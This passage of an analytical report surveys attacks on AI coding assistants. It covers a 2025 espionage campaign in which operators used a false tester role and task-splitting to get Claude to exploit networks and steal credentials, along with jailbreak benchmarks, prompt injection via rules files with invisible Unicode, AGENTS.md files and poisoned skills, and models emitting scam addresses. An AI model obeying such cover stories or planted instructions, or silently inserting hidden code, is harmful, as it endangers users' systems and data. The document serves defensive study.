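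Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, an operator entered a target and gave Claude the cover story. The campaign had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In the second phase, Claude mapped the targets' networks and looked for valuable systems such as databases. In the third, it searched for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and tested that code. In Anthropic's example, this third phase took Claude one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

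Once inside a network, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems. In the fifth phase, it stole data. In Anthropic's example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords), and created a hidden account for later access. It then sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. This took two to six hours, and an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. From other victims, Claude took system configurations and sensitive operational data. Anthropic named no victims and did not say how much data was stolen.

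In the last phase, Claude documented the operation so the operators could resume it or hand it over. Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed their continuing access to other teams.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated from the pace and volume of requests that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a summary published with the report, Anthropic said humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Anthropic originally wrote in the summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second at its peak, but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

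Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Detection and outside doubts

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company investigated its extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers (automatic misuse filters) and began developing earlier warnings of autonomous attacks. Monitoring stopped the campaign, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

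Several security experts complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which other organisations can use to check whether the same group has attacked them. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same criticism and added that the attackers used standard techniques that existing tools could detect. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners.

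Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often humans had intervened. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework had been the hardest part and had taken a lot of human work. A person also had to review Claude's initial findings before it went on to test for weaknesses. Klein said this human involvement was why Anthropic did not call the campaign fully automatic, and estimated that it would have needed about ten people without AI. The 80 to 90% estimate is the AI's share of tactical work during the attacks, not of the whole project.

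Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein cited the choice of targets and overlaps with earlier Chinese operations. The hackers also kept office hours and took weekends off. But Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state-sponsored group would use a closely monitored American model instead of a private one, and suggested that it may have wanted the publicity.

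These objections mostly concern the AI's importance and the hackers' identity. Murray did not find the false role surprising, because people have used role-play to get around models' safeguards since the early days of ChatGPT. Claude Code refused when Murray openly asked it for a hacking program. But the account of how the operators got past such refusals comes from Anthropic alone. The company did not publish the operators' prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the false role contributed and how much splitting the work into smaller tasks did.

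### Why a chat cannot prove authorisation

A penetration tester and a thief may run the same commands, but the tester has the owner's permission. That permission is usually recorded in a contract that the model has no access to. If asked for proof, the user could paste in a forged contract as easily as type a false statement. The model may detect an inconsistent story, for instance if a supposed tester asks it to sort a client's data by intelligence value, but it cannot detect a consistent lie this way.

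Researchers have tested models on requests with this kind of cover story. In *ASTRA*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an automated system that searches for prompts that coding assistants respond to unsafely, and released 1,995 prompts covering 41 families of techniques. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) describe many of these as harmful requests presented as penetration tests, compliance audits or security research. Each prompt comes with a note explaining the harm behind it. Young and Moody had five AI models classify the prompts, and by majority vote more than 99% were requests for working code rather than just information.

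Xu and colleagues tested the full ASTRA system in a tournament against coding models that other teams had hardened against attack. On security questions, where a safe model should not reveal how to carry out malicious activity, ASTRA succeeded more than 70% of the time overall. Against one team's system, it succeeded over 90% of the time, up from 22% for an earlier version of the attack.

The researchers' website, PurCL's *About ASTRA*, gives results for nine widely available models, all from 2025 or earlier. An attack succeeded if the model revealed operational details, a lower bar than producing a working program. Average success rates on security questions ranged from 51% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 84% for a small Mistral model, with GPT-5 at 69%. One category covered sending stolen data out over the same connection an intruder uses to control a machine. Attacks in that category succeeded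 47% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet and 66% on GPT-5.

ASTRA's results show that realistic professional requests can get harmful answers, but they do not measure the effect of claiming permission. To measure that, the researchers would have had to send the same requests with and without the claim. Comparing ASTRA's rates with those for openly malicious requests in other collections would not isolate the effect either. Young and Moody explain that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable because researchers wrote the prompts and judged the answers differently.

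### How splitting hides the purpose

A false claim of permission misleads a model about the purpose of the work. Splitting an attack into separate requests can hide its purpose altogether, because each step also has innocent uses. Scanning a network, checking whether a password works and copying a database are all routine tasks in some jobs. In the 2025 campaign, the hackers' framework kept track of the overall attack and gave Claude the steps separately.

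Splitting the attack into separate tasks cannot have hidden everything, because Claude also extracted password hashes, created hidden accounts and wrote detailed records of the attacks, all of which look like parts of an intrusion even on their own. The false role probably mattered most for these tasks, since a penetration tester might request them.

ASTRA provides some controlled evidence on splitting. It breaks a type of malware into recognised attack techniques, then breaks those into basic operations. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Encrypting the files involves listing them, applying a standard encryption function and deleting the originals, each of which is harmless in other settings. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to list the steps of an attack but still fail to recognise the attack from those steps.

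The researchers tested how much each part of ASTRA mattered by removing one at a time and repeating the tests on security questions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. "Follow-up" means that after a refusal, ASTRA prompts the model to explain the refusal and rewords the request to exploit any flaw in the explanation. "Recent facts" are real-world details, such as the address of a harmful website, that are too new or obscure for the model to recognise.

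| System attacked | Full ASTRA | Without splitting | Without follow-up | Without recent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 98 | 53 | 90 | 48 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98 | 64 | 50 | 50 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 96 | 50 | 78 | 46 |
| Model trained to garble unsafe answers | 90 | 54 | 70 | 45 |
| Llama Guard, a safety filter | 60 | 39 | 40 | 38 |

Removing the splitting lowered the success rate by 21 to 46 percentage points, and removing the recent facts lowered it even more on every system. The three named models are small, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

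In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) studied harmful tasks split across the turns of a conversation. They began with 387 short descriptions of malicious programs in 13 categories, including backdoors and keyloggers, which record what a person types. From these they generated 1,821 direct requests and 5,430 versions that used known jailbreak methods. They also produced 3,601 conversations in which a language model had broken a harmful task into up to five subtasks. Each turn has a label for how suspicious the conversation has become by that point, from benign to malicious.

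Models rejected the split requests much less often than the single ones. The rejection rate fell by 54 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 45 points for GPT-4o and 37.5 points for a Claude Haiku model. Some of this drop may be due to the randomly chosen jailbreak methods that the researchers also added to the split conversations. They measured how often models refused, not whether the answers could be combined into a working program.

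Most of these models came out in 2024. Kumar and Maple's 2026 results with longer programming tasks suggest that newer ones have a similar weakness.

Training can help a model recognise a split request. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on other examples from their collection, which raised its average rejection rate from 49% to 80%. This average includes a test on logic bombs, programs that do damage when a certain condition is met. The training examples contained no logic bombs, but the model's rejection rate for them still rose from 38% to 71%. Its average score on ordinary coding tests fell by less than a point. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt instead raised the average rejection rate to only 56%. The researchers did not report these gains separately for split and single requests.

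Zhou and colleagues argue that a model should help with the harmless early steps and stop when the conversation as a whole shows malicious intent. A model can do this only if the steps are in the same conversation. The 2025 hackers spread theirs over many sessions and instances of Claude, so a provider has to compare activity across sessions and accounts to see the pattern. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its activity over time.

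The same difficulty applies to a test script that leaks data, since a user could use separate conversations to request the code that reads the data, the code that packages it and the code that sends it.

### When the tester is telling the truth

Most people who say they are testing security may well be honest. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* acknowledges that many security professionals do legitimate work that overlaps with what its filters block. A company that wants to know whether its CI jobs could leak secrets might reasonably ask for a script that tries to send out a fake secret. An attacker could ask for the same script and substitute a real one.

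Stating an honest purpose can even lead a model to refuse. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would help make sense of deliberately obscured code. The model refused in all five runs when the request mentioned security, but in only one of five when it described the task in practical terms. Five runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the result suggests a problem with having models rely on stated purposes, since an honest tester who explains the work may get a refusal and an attacker can leave the explanation out.

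Refusing more often would also block harmless requests. One system in the ASTRA tournament tended to keep refusing once it had refused something, and it turned away 51 of the 122 harmless requests that followed a refusal.

### Checking identity outside the chat

AI companies have responded by checking who their users are before letting them do sensitive security work. The model then has more to go on than a claim in the chat. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the safeguards for approved users at three levels:

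- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported weakness is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations must provide their registration details.
- Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and is open only to organisations. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They must also provide evidence of their skills, such as professional certificates or a past test report with the confidential parts removed.
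- Specialized Access covers high-risk testing of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher levels for people who could prove they worked in cyber defence. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists large banks and security companies among the first participants.

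Such checks make the 2025 hackers' lie harder to use. An impostor would need a convincing false identity or access to an approved account, and the company could later trace the activity to a verified customer. Anthropic also requires extra login protection and access keys that are replaced often, which should make approved accounts harder to steal.

Much of the burden of verification falls on honest testers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing Red Team decisions. An independent penetration tester cannot get Red Team Access as an individual. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Firms that test clients' systems need a separate approval for that work. Even approved users may have some requests refused.

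Participants also give up some privacy, because Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Another version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that people review automated safety warnings by default. It also says that the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it considers the legal environment in which an applicant operates. Some legitimate testers may therefore be unable to join.

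Verification establishes who the user is, but a verified tester could still attack a system outside the agreed scope. For an in-house team, Anthropic has the applicant's confirmation that each test is authorised, but the model cannot independently check that a test on a particular target is authorised.

Identity checks would probably do even less to stop someone from requesting a test script that leaks data. Anthropic tells users that they do not need verification for everyday secure development, and a test that uploads its results would normally look like everyday development, so the user would not have to pose as a security tester.

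## Instructions planted in data sets and project files

Checking a user's identity does not help when the user is honest and the harmful instructions come from someone else, as in an indirect prompt injection. Researchers have shown how this can work through scraped data, configuration files that guide coding assistants, and packages that teach agents new tasks. In October 2026, a security company reported finding such an attack on a customer's computer.

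### From a contaminated post to accepted code

Unit 42's 2025 simulation began with a common task. A user asked an assistant for code to analyse posts they had collected from the social network X, and attached a small sample to show how the data was organised.

Anyone can publish a post on X, so an attacker can get text into such a collection without touching the user's computer. One post in the sample contained planted instructions that began with a fake error message and then gave the assistant a secret task. It had to get the user to run code that contacted the attacker's server and ran whatever command the server sent back. It also had to disguise the server's address and find a natural-looking excuse for the code. Unit 42 had adapted these instructions from a prompt that other researchers published after attacking Microsoft's Bing Chat.

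The assistant wrote the analysis program, with code to load the posts, count them and plot the results. It also added a function whose name suggested that it fetched more data. The function contacted the server, ran the command it received and printed a message about fetching data. A programmer skimming an analysis script would expect it to gather data, so neither the name nor the web request would look odd.

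Unit 42 expects that many users would paste such code into their project, or click a button to insert it, and then run it to check the output. The attacker's command would already have run by the time they saw the output. A coding agent with permission to run commands could have executed the backdoor with even less user involvement.

Unit 42 gave one worked example and did not name the assistant or report how often the attack succeeded. It advises users to examine the material they attach and to read suggested code before running it. Reading the code is probably more practical, since few people will check thousands of scraped posts for instructions.

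### What a backdoor has in common with a leak

The added function was a remote-control backdoor. It received commands and did not itself send out the user's data, but an attacker could steal data by sending the function a command to read and upload a file.

Like an exfiltration channel, a backdoor of this kind needs an outgoing connection to an address the user did not choose, runs with the user's permissions, and hides in a step with a plausible purpose. Blocking connections to unapproved addresses would stop both the backdoor and a direct leak.

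Tracing data from source to sink works less well against a backdoor. The script may not mention any password, because the attacker can send the command to read one later. A trial run is also weak evidence that the script is safe, since the server may return a different command the next time. It is safer for a reviewer to question any code that downloads something and then executes it, whatever the script does with secrets.

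Test scripts often download sample data during set-up, so a function like the one in Unit 42's simulation would fit into a test at least as easily as into an analysis program, though Unit 42 did not try this.

### How readily models follow planted text

In an early test under simple conditions, described in *MaPPing Your Model*, Heibel and Lowd (2024) placed a text of fewer than 500 characters before an ordinary programming task. They had models complete 164 short Python functions, ten times each. One of the texts called for three extra lines that printed the program's arguments, the Python version and the folders Python searches for code. Heibel and Lowd call this attack "exfil", but the lines only print the data, so an attacker would also need a way to read the program's output.

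The nine models in the results included the lines in 85% to 100% of the programs. The added lines rarely broke the code. GPT-4 Omni's programs passed their tests 87.9% of the time without the planted text and 88.6% with it, and Claude 3 Opus's passed 83.9% and 83.1% of the time. The pass rate of the weakest model, Llama 3 8B, fell from 53.5% to 47.3%. A user who relied on the tests would have little reason to suspect the stronger models' code.

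The most capable models also followed the planted text at least as reliably as the weaker ones, so better programming ability offered no protection. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the text appeared directly beside the task, it asked for something programmers often do when debugging, and no model had to be persuaded to drop a refusal.

Later researchers tested complete coding tools. In *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), prompt injections against the AI code editor Cursor succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of attempts, depending on the kind of project. The problem persists in newer models. In 2026 the AI Now Institute built a proof-of-concept exploit against Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Both agents were searching code for vulnerabilities, using models that included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

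### A rules file with invisible text

A contaminated post affects only the conversations in which somebody attaches it, but a contaminated rules file can affect many more. A rules file is a configuration file that tells a coding assistant how a project's developers want code written, for example which formatting to use. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) explains that such files are useful because language models do not normally remember earlier sessions, and the file gives them the same background every time.

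Rules files spread quickly from the middle of 2024. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) collected more than 12,000 Cursor rules files from 11,427 repositories. The 65 files it examined more closely contained mostly guidance on code quality, engineering practices and project structure, and covered security less often. Developers share rules files publicly, so a team may adopt one written by a stranger.

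*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that the security company Pillar Security named the Rules File Backdoor. Pillar prepared a rules file whose visible text only recommended good practice for writing web pages, and used invisible characters to hide further instructions in it. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the hidden text told the assistant to add an outside script at the end of every file, described this as a security measure required by company policy, and told the assistant not to mention it.

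Pillar then asked Cursor for a simple web page. Cursor included a line that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, and its reply did not mention the addition. GitHub Copilot behaved the same way.

The instructions are hidden using invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that gives every text character a number. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes two ways to write a message with these characters. One uses two invisible characters as the zeros and ones of a binary code, with eight characters for each letter. The other uses an obsolete set of invisible characters, one for each ordinary letter or symbol. A person sees a normal file, while the model may receive every invisible character as a separate token. A model that receives the characters may not be able to decode them, but the assistants in Pillar's demonstration evidently could.

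Another trick uses characters that set text direction (left to right or right to left), which can make code appear in a different order from the one the computer follows. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* announced an alert for those characters in 2021, before coding assistants were common. Language models made hidden text more dangerous because plain sentences, as well as code, can now change what a program does.

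Hidden characters have some legitimate uses, such as joining the parts of an emoji, but a rules file seldom needs long runs of them, so a scan for such runs can easily find this kind of concealment. The scan would miss a harmful instruction written in visible words, which a hurried reviewer might mistake for a sensible house rule.

The attack also hid only the instruction. The line that loaded the outside script was in plain text in the finished page, where a careful reader could see it. Karliner's claim that the method defeats human checks altogether is too strong for this example. A developer would have had no warning from the rules file or the assistant's explanation, and could have noticed the attack only in the generated code.

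### Why a standing file affects many later tasks

An assistant rereads the rules file for each new task, so an attacker has to get a poisoned file into a project only once. After that, the file can influence the code the assistant writes for everyone on the team. Karliner points out that the hidden text often survives when somebody forks the project, and that a poisoned file could arrive through routes such as developer forums, project templates and pull requests to popular repositories. At the time, the characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve pull requests.

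Repetition makes even an unreliable attack worthwhile. Suppose an assistant obeyed the hidden text in only 5% of tasks. A team that made 100 requests would get about five affected pieces of code, and if the requests were independent, the chance of at least one would be more than 99%. Deleting the rules file would not fix code already written, so the team would have to check everything the assistant produced while the file was in place.

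Karliner suggests that a rule about good debugging practice could make an assistant add code that sends out environment variables, database passwords or customer data, but Pillar did not demonstrate a data leak. A similar rule about test reports could affect every new test in a project. *Beyond the Prompt* notes that rules for some assistants already cover tasks such as running tests and deploying code, so a line about how to report results would not look out of place.

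### The vendors' responses

Pillar informed Cursor's makers on 26 February 2025. On 6 March they replied that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a fuller demonstration the next day, but Cursor's makers did not change their view. GitHub answered on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

That position has some merit, since a user can reject generated code and no vendor can check every rules file. But a person cannot review text that the screen does not show. On 1 May, GitHub (2025) acted on this part of the problem by announcing a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. It referred readers to Pillar's research and advised them to open such files in an editor that displays the characters and check that they are necessary. The warning does not remove the characters, and it helps only if somebody looks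 at the file on GitHub's website before an assistant uses it.

Cursor's makers responded differently to a more specific flaw a few months later. Check Point Research found that once a user had approved a project's configuration for outside tools, somebody could change the command in it without triggering another approval. The researchers reported this on 16 July 2025. Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July, and although the release notes did not list the flaw, the researchers' tests confirmed that the update fixed it. A vendor can add a missing approval step without changing what the product is for, whereas following the rules file is the product's intended behaviour.

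### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

The same difficulty arose in a real attack. Codex looks for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where a user starts it, and follows the instructions there. In October 2026, Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had found a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder.

*AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file containing 13 kilobytes of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, the file presented installing a malicious software package as preparation for the user's task. Forever Security's monitoring software recognised the package and blocked the installation before any of its code ran.

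The investigators could not establish how the file reached the computer, but they showed that a website could have put it there. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking and can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems make it difficult for a downloaded program to run without approval, but they do not restrict text files in this way, even though a coding agent may act on their contents.

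Forever Security repeated the attack on both Codex and Claude Code, and Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. About half of the company's customers had started a coding agent in the Downloads folder at some point, which suggests that working there is not a rare mistake. Both figures come from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and its customers may not be typical.

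Forever Security seems too pessimistic in saying that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, on the grounds that an agent that obeys an instruction file in its folder is working as designed. A vendor could, for instance, make an agent ask before it trusts a new instruction file, or ignore such files in a folder that websites can write to. Either change would make the agent somewhat less convenient to use, and neither would help if a user approved a malicious file.

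Other researchers have planted instructions for Codex in the same kind of file. NVIDIA's security testers used a malicious dependency, outside code that a project relies on, to plant instructions in AGENTS.md. They acknowledge that the attacker can already run some code on the machine. Backslash Security reported a prompt injection through an instruction file that Codex trusts by default. That method no longer works, but the company says Codex's safety checks still depend on the mode it runs in. It advises against using the unattended mode on a repository that somebody else wrote, and recommends checking instruction files as carefully as build scripts in CI.

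### Harmful examples in agent skills

A rules file gives general guidance, while an agent skill teaches a coding agent a particular task, such as editing presentations. According to *SkillGate* (2026), a skill usually consists of a text document with step-by-step instructions and a description that helps the agent decide when to load the skill. Skills often include code templates or scripts. Ordinary code scanners may not check the instructions because they are prose. A project can mislead an agent even if it contains no malicious code, as in a Mozilla 0DIN demonstration covered by eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026).

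Developers can download skills from public marketplaces, one of which offers more than 630,000 with no mandatory security review. Malicious skills appear to be uncommon. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a check of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630.

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, studied skills whose documentation includes harmful logic in a code example or configuration template, without any open instruction to do harm. An agent tends to treat the example as the approved way to do the job, copy it into its own code and run that code. The researchers call this Document-Driven Implicit Payload Execution (DDIPE).

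One of their examples closely resembles a leaking test script. A skill for reading PDF files includes a sample function that extracts the text correctly but also collects all the environment variables and sends them to an address that looks like an internal company service. If the transfer fails, the function carries on without an error message, much as the altered Codecov script did. The agent is given this code as a working example to imitate, so it never receives a harmful request that it could refuse.

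Qu and colleagues wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand the collection to 1,070. Nearly half tampered with the sources a project gets its software packages from. About 12% stole environment variables and 9% stole other credentials, so the overall results mostly concern attacks other than direct data theft.

The researchers tested every skill on eight combinations of coding agent and model. Each time, they asked the agent to use the skill to process a file, as a developer might when delegating a routine task. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of all 1,070 attempts. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that relied on the model's own refusals, and Gemini CLI is Google's command-line agent.

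| Agent and model | Refused | Wrote harmful code only | Also ran it | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 81.9 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.0 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 56.4 | 6.4 | 27.1 | 10.1 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 25.5 | 64.5 |
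| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 27.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 61.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 6.5 |

The sum of the two middle outcomes, called the bypass rate, ranged from 11.6% to 33.5%. This is the more useful measure for test scripts because even if an agent writes a harmful test without running it, a developer or a CI job will probably run it later.

Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest bypass rate, but only because most of its attempts ended in technical errors. Among its 417 attempts without such errors, the rate was about 30%, compared with 76% of 380 for OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5. These recalculated rates are uncertain because the attempts that ended in errors may have differed from the others, but the original figures do not show that Codex was the safest system.

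Qu and colleagues also compared DDIPE with open instructions to carry out the harmful action, using only one of the eight combinations, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The agent never acted on the open instructions, but it ran the code from 2.3% of the poisoned skills. The examples therefore occasionally got past a defence that blocked direct commands.

Models differed sharply in how often they ran data-theft attacks. On Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the 82 attacks designed to send data over the network, GLM-4.7 ran 1.2% and MiniMax-M2.5 ran 19.5%. For attacks designed to steal credentials or environment variables, the rates were 2.3%, 3.7% and 17.8%, respectively. These figures exclude cases where the agent wrote the code without running it.

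All the rates assume the agent has already loaded the malicious skill. An attacker would first have to get a developer to install it and the agent to choose it, perhaps from among hundreds of others.

### What the defences caught

The choice of agent made a large difference. GLM-4.7 ran 26 of the malicious examples on Claude Code and 290 on OpenHands. It refused 219 of those 290 on Claude Code, which has its own permission checks and limits on file access.

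Sonnet 4.6 ran 25 harmful examples on Claude Code and 115 on OpenHands. Only five of the skills it refused on Claude Code ran on OpenHands, so Qu and colleagues conclude that protections like Claude Code's hardly matter for a well-trained model. If both counts are correct, though, most of the additional cases must be ones in which Sonnet wrote the harmful code on both systems but ran it only on OpenHands. Claude Code's protections, or some other difference between the two systems, apparently stopped the code from running.

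A scanner designed for agent skills caught 90.7% of the 1,070 samples. Of the 99 it missed, 27 (2.5% of all samples) also got past the models' refusals. The missed skills looked like compliance reports, settings changes or routine server maintenance, and contained none of the wording the scanner searches for.

Using several models could catch more malicious skills, because the models missed different ones. On Claude Code, 144 to 219 malicious skills got past each model, but only 17 got past all three. A marketplace could have several models examine each skill and reject it if any of them objected, though this would cost more and might turn away useful skills. Qu and colleagues tested only malicious skills, so their results cannot show how often the scanner or a panel of models would raise a false alarm.

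The researchers also reported four weaknesses to the makers of the agents, who confirmed all of them and fixed two:

- OpenHands added a standing warning that material from a repository is untrusted. The model then refused all three attacks that had previously worked. This is encouraging, but three cases are too few to show that the warning is reliable.
- Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder when it ran in CI, so a settings file in the project could approve commands in advance. Those commands could then read the job's secrets. Google's fix took away the automatic permissions.
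- Codex created three files that redirected later package installations or contained an attacker's access token. Its sandbox, which limits where the agent can write, allowed this because projects normally contain such files.
- Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's content as instructions to carry out, without asking for separate permission.

Removing a malicious skill may not end the problem if the agent writes new skills from old ones. *EVOMAL* (2026) tested this with eight planted skills, each containing a useful programming aid surrounded by the same code, which was labeled as collecting usage statistics. Agents copied that code into new skills and gave them new names. The skill that ran Python tests was one of the two that contributed most to this spread. Searching for the original skills' names would miss the copies, so a team cleaning up after such an attack would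 have to search for the copied code.

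## Harmful addresses in code nobody meant to be harmful: the Scam2Prompt audit

The remaining route to a leak is for the model itself to supply a scammer's address from its training data. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models do this, after a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in November 2024.

### How the user lost the money

The user wanted a Python script to buy a cryptocurrency token. ChatGPT first wrote one for the wrong blockchain, Ethereum, so the user asked for Solana. The next script used a legitimate Solana library. The user then said the script had to buy the token through Pump.fun, a popular trading site that had no official way for programs to place trades. ChatGPT's new script sent the order to a web address that looked like a Solana service but belonged to scammers.

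The script's order included the private key to the user's wallet. Anyone with this key controls everything in the wallet, so legitimate trading services never ask for it. Instead, the user's computer signs each transaction with the key and sends only the signature.

The script failed at first, and the user went back to ChatGPT several times for help with the errors. Within 30 minutes after the user ran the final version, all the cryptocurrency in the wallet had moved to an attacker's account.

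This script read a secret, packaged it and sent it out without disguising any of these steps. Chen and colleagues reproduce the relevant lines, which include a field labelled as the private key and a comment with instructions to fill it in. An experienced cryptocurrency developer would probably have recognised the danger. The user had several chances to notice it while debugging, but someone trying to clear an error message may not check who owns a web address.

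The scammers had posted documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a platform for developers. The documentation described buying tokens on Pump.fun through Solana in much the same words as the user's request. Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT produced the address because of this close match and because no official service matched the request. This is plausible, but OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders cannot confirm it. A web search during the chat, if ChatGPT ran one, could also have supplied the address. In August 2025 the scam was still running under a slightly different address.

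### From scam sites to coding requests

To find out whether this was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues built an automated audit, also called Scam2Prompt. It works in five steps:

1. It takes known scam addresses from two public blocklists. One, with 187,555 entries, belongs to MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet. The other, with 119,828, belongs to the anti-phishing company PhishFort. Most of the sites had disappeared or were unusable, which left 28,570 pages.
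2. A crawler collects the visible text of each page and avoids downloading anything that could contain malware.
3. A language model works out what the site claims to offer and writes short coding requests on that subject. Three models did this and produced 265,114 requests.
4. Other models write code for each request. The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.
5. The system extracts every web address from the code and checks it with three detectors: ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. It counts an address as malicious if any of them flags it.

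In one example, the scam site offered to "mix" bitcoins to obscure where they came from. A model wrote a request for a script to place an order with this service, and the code generated from that request contained an address on the scam site. ChainPatrol and SecLookup flagged the address, but Google Safe Browsing rated it safe.

The requests contained no jailbreaks or planted instructions.

### What the 4.24% figure measures

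On average, 4.24% of the generated programs contained a malicious address. Four models each answered nearly all of the more than 265,000 requests, so the researchers checked about 1.06 million programs. Nearly 44,000 of them contained a flagged address. The project's website, *Scam2Prompt* (2026), mistakenly gives the number of requests as the number of programs.

The 4.24% is the average for 12 pairings, each combining one model that wrote requests and one that wrote code. The lowest rate was 3.19%, when DeepSeek-V3 answered Llama 4 Scout's requests, and the highest was 5.94%, when GPT-4o answered GPT-4o-mini's. Allowing the models more randomness made little difference, with rates of 4.19% to 5.09% in the four pairings repeated this way.

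The audit measures the risk in subjects that scammers already exploit, so a developer should not expect one in 24 ordinary programs to contain a scam address. The researchers based every request on a scam site and told the models to write requests likely to lead another model to that particular page. The figure also does not show how many programs would leak data. The researchers counted a program as malicious if it contained one flagged address, whether it sent a password there or only downloaded a page, and they did not run the programs.

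The detectors make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues note that a legitimate site may stay on a blocklist after its owners recover it from hackers, while a new scam may not be listed yet. Accepting a flag from any one of three detectors catches more scams but produces more false alarms. Young and Moody point out that the labels come entirely from automated detectors. MetaMask's maintainers provided some human confirmation when they verified 62 sites that the audit had found and added them to their blocklist.

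### Memory or guesswork?

Chen and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models have learned scam addresses from the public web. All four models produced malicious addresses on the same 2,029 domains. The three companies that built the models gathered their training data separately, which suggests that the scam sites were common enough for each company to collect them.

But the models were also answering the same requests, and of the 3,150 requests that led all four models to a malicious address, 1,991 already contained a known scam address or domain that a model could copy. A request can also name a service without giving its address, like one that asked for code to check in for a flight through "Skyroutez". A model that had never seen the site could guess an address by adding a common ending to the name.

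In a later test with newer models, requests that contained no scam address produced 7,134 different malicious addresses, and 4,451 of them were not on the original blocklists. This is the strongest evidence that the models were not simply copying the addresses the audit had started from, although they could have guessed some of the new ones. Many no longer worked when the researchers checked them.

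A user's password is stolen whether the model remembered the thief's address or guessed it, but the remedy differs. Chen and colleagues suggest removing suspicious addresses from training data, or adjusting a trained model to weaken its association between ordinary tasks and scam sites. Neither would reliably stop a model from inventing a plausible address for a service the user has named.

### A harder test for newer models

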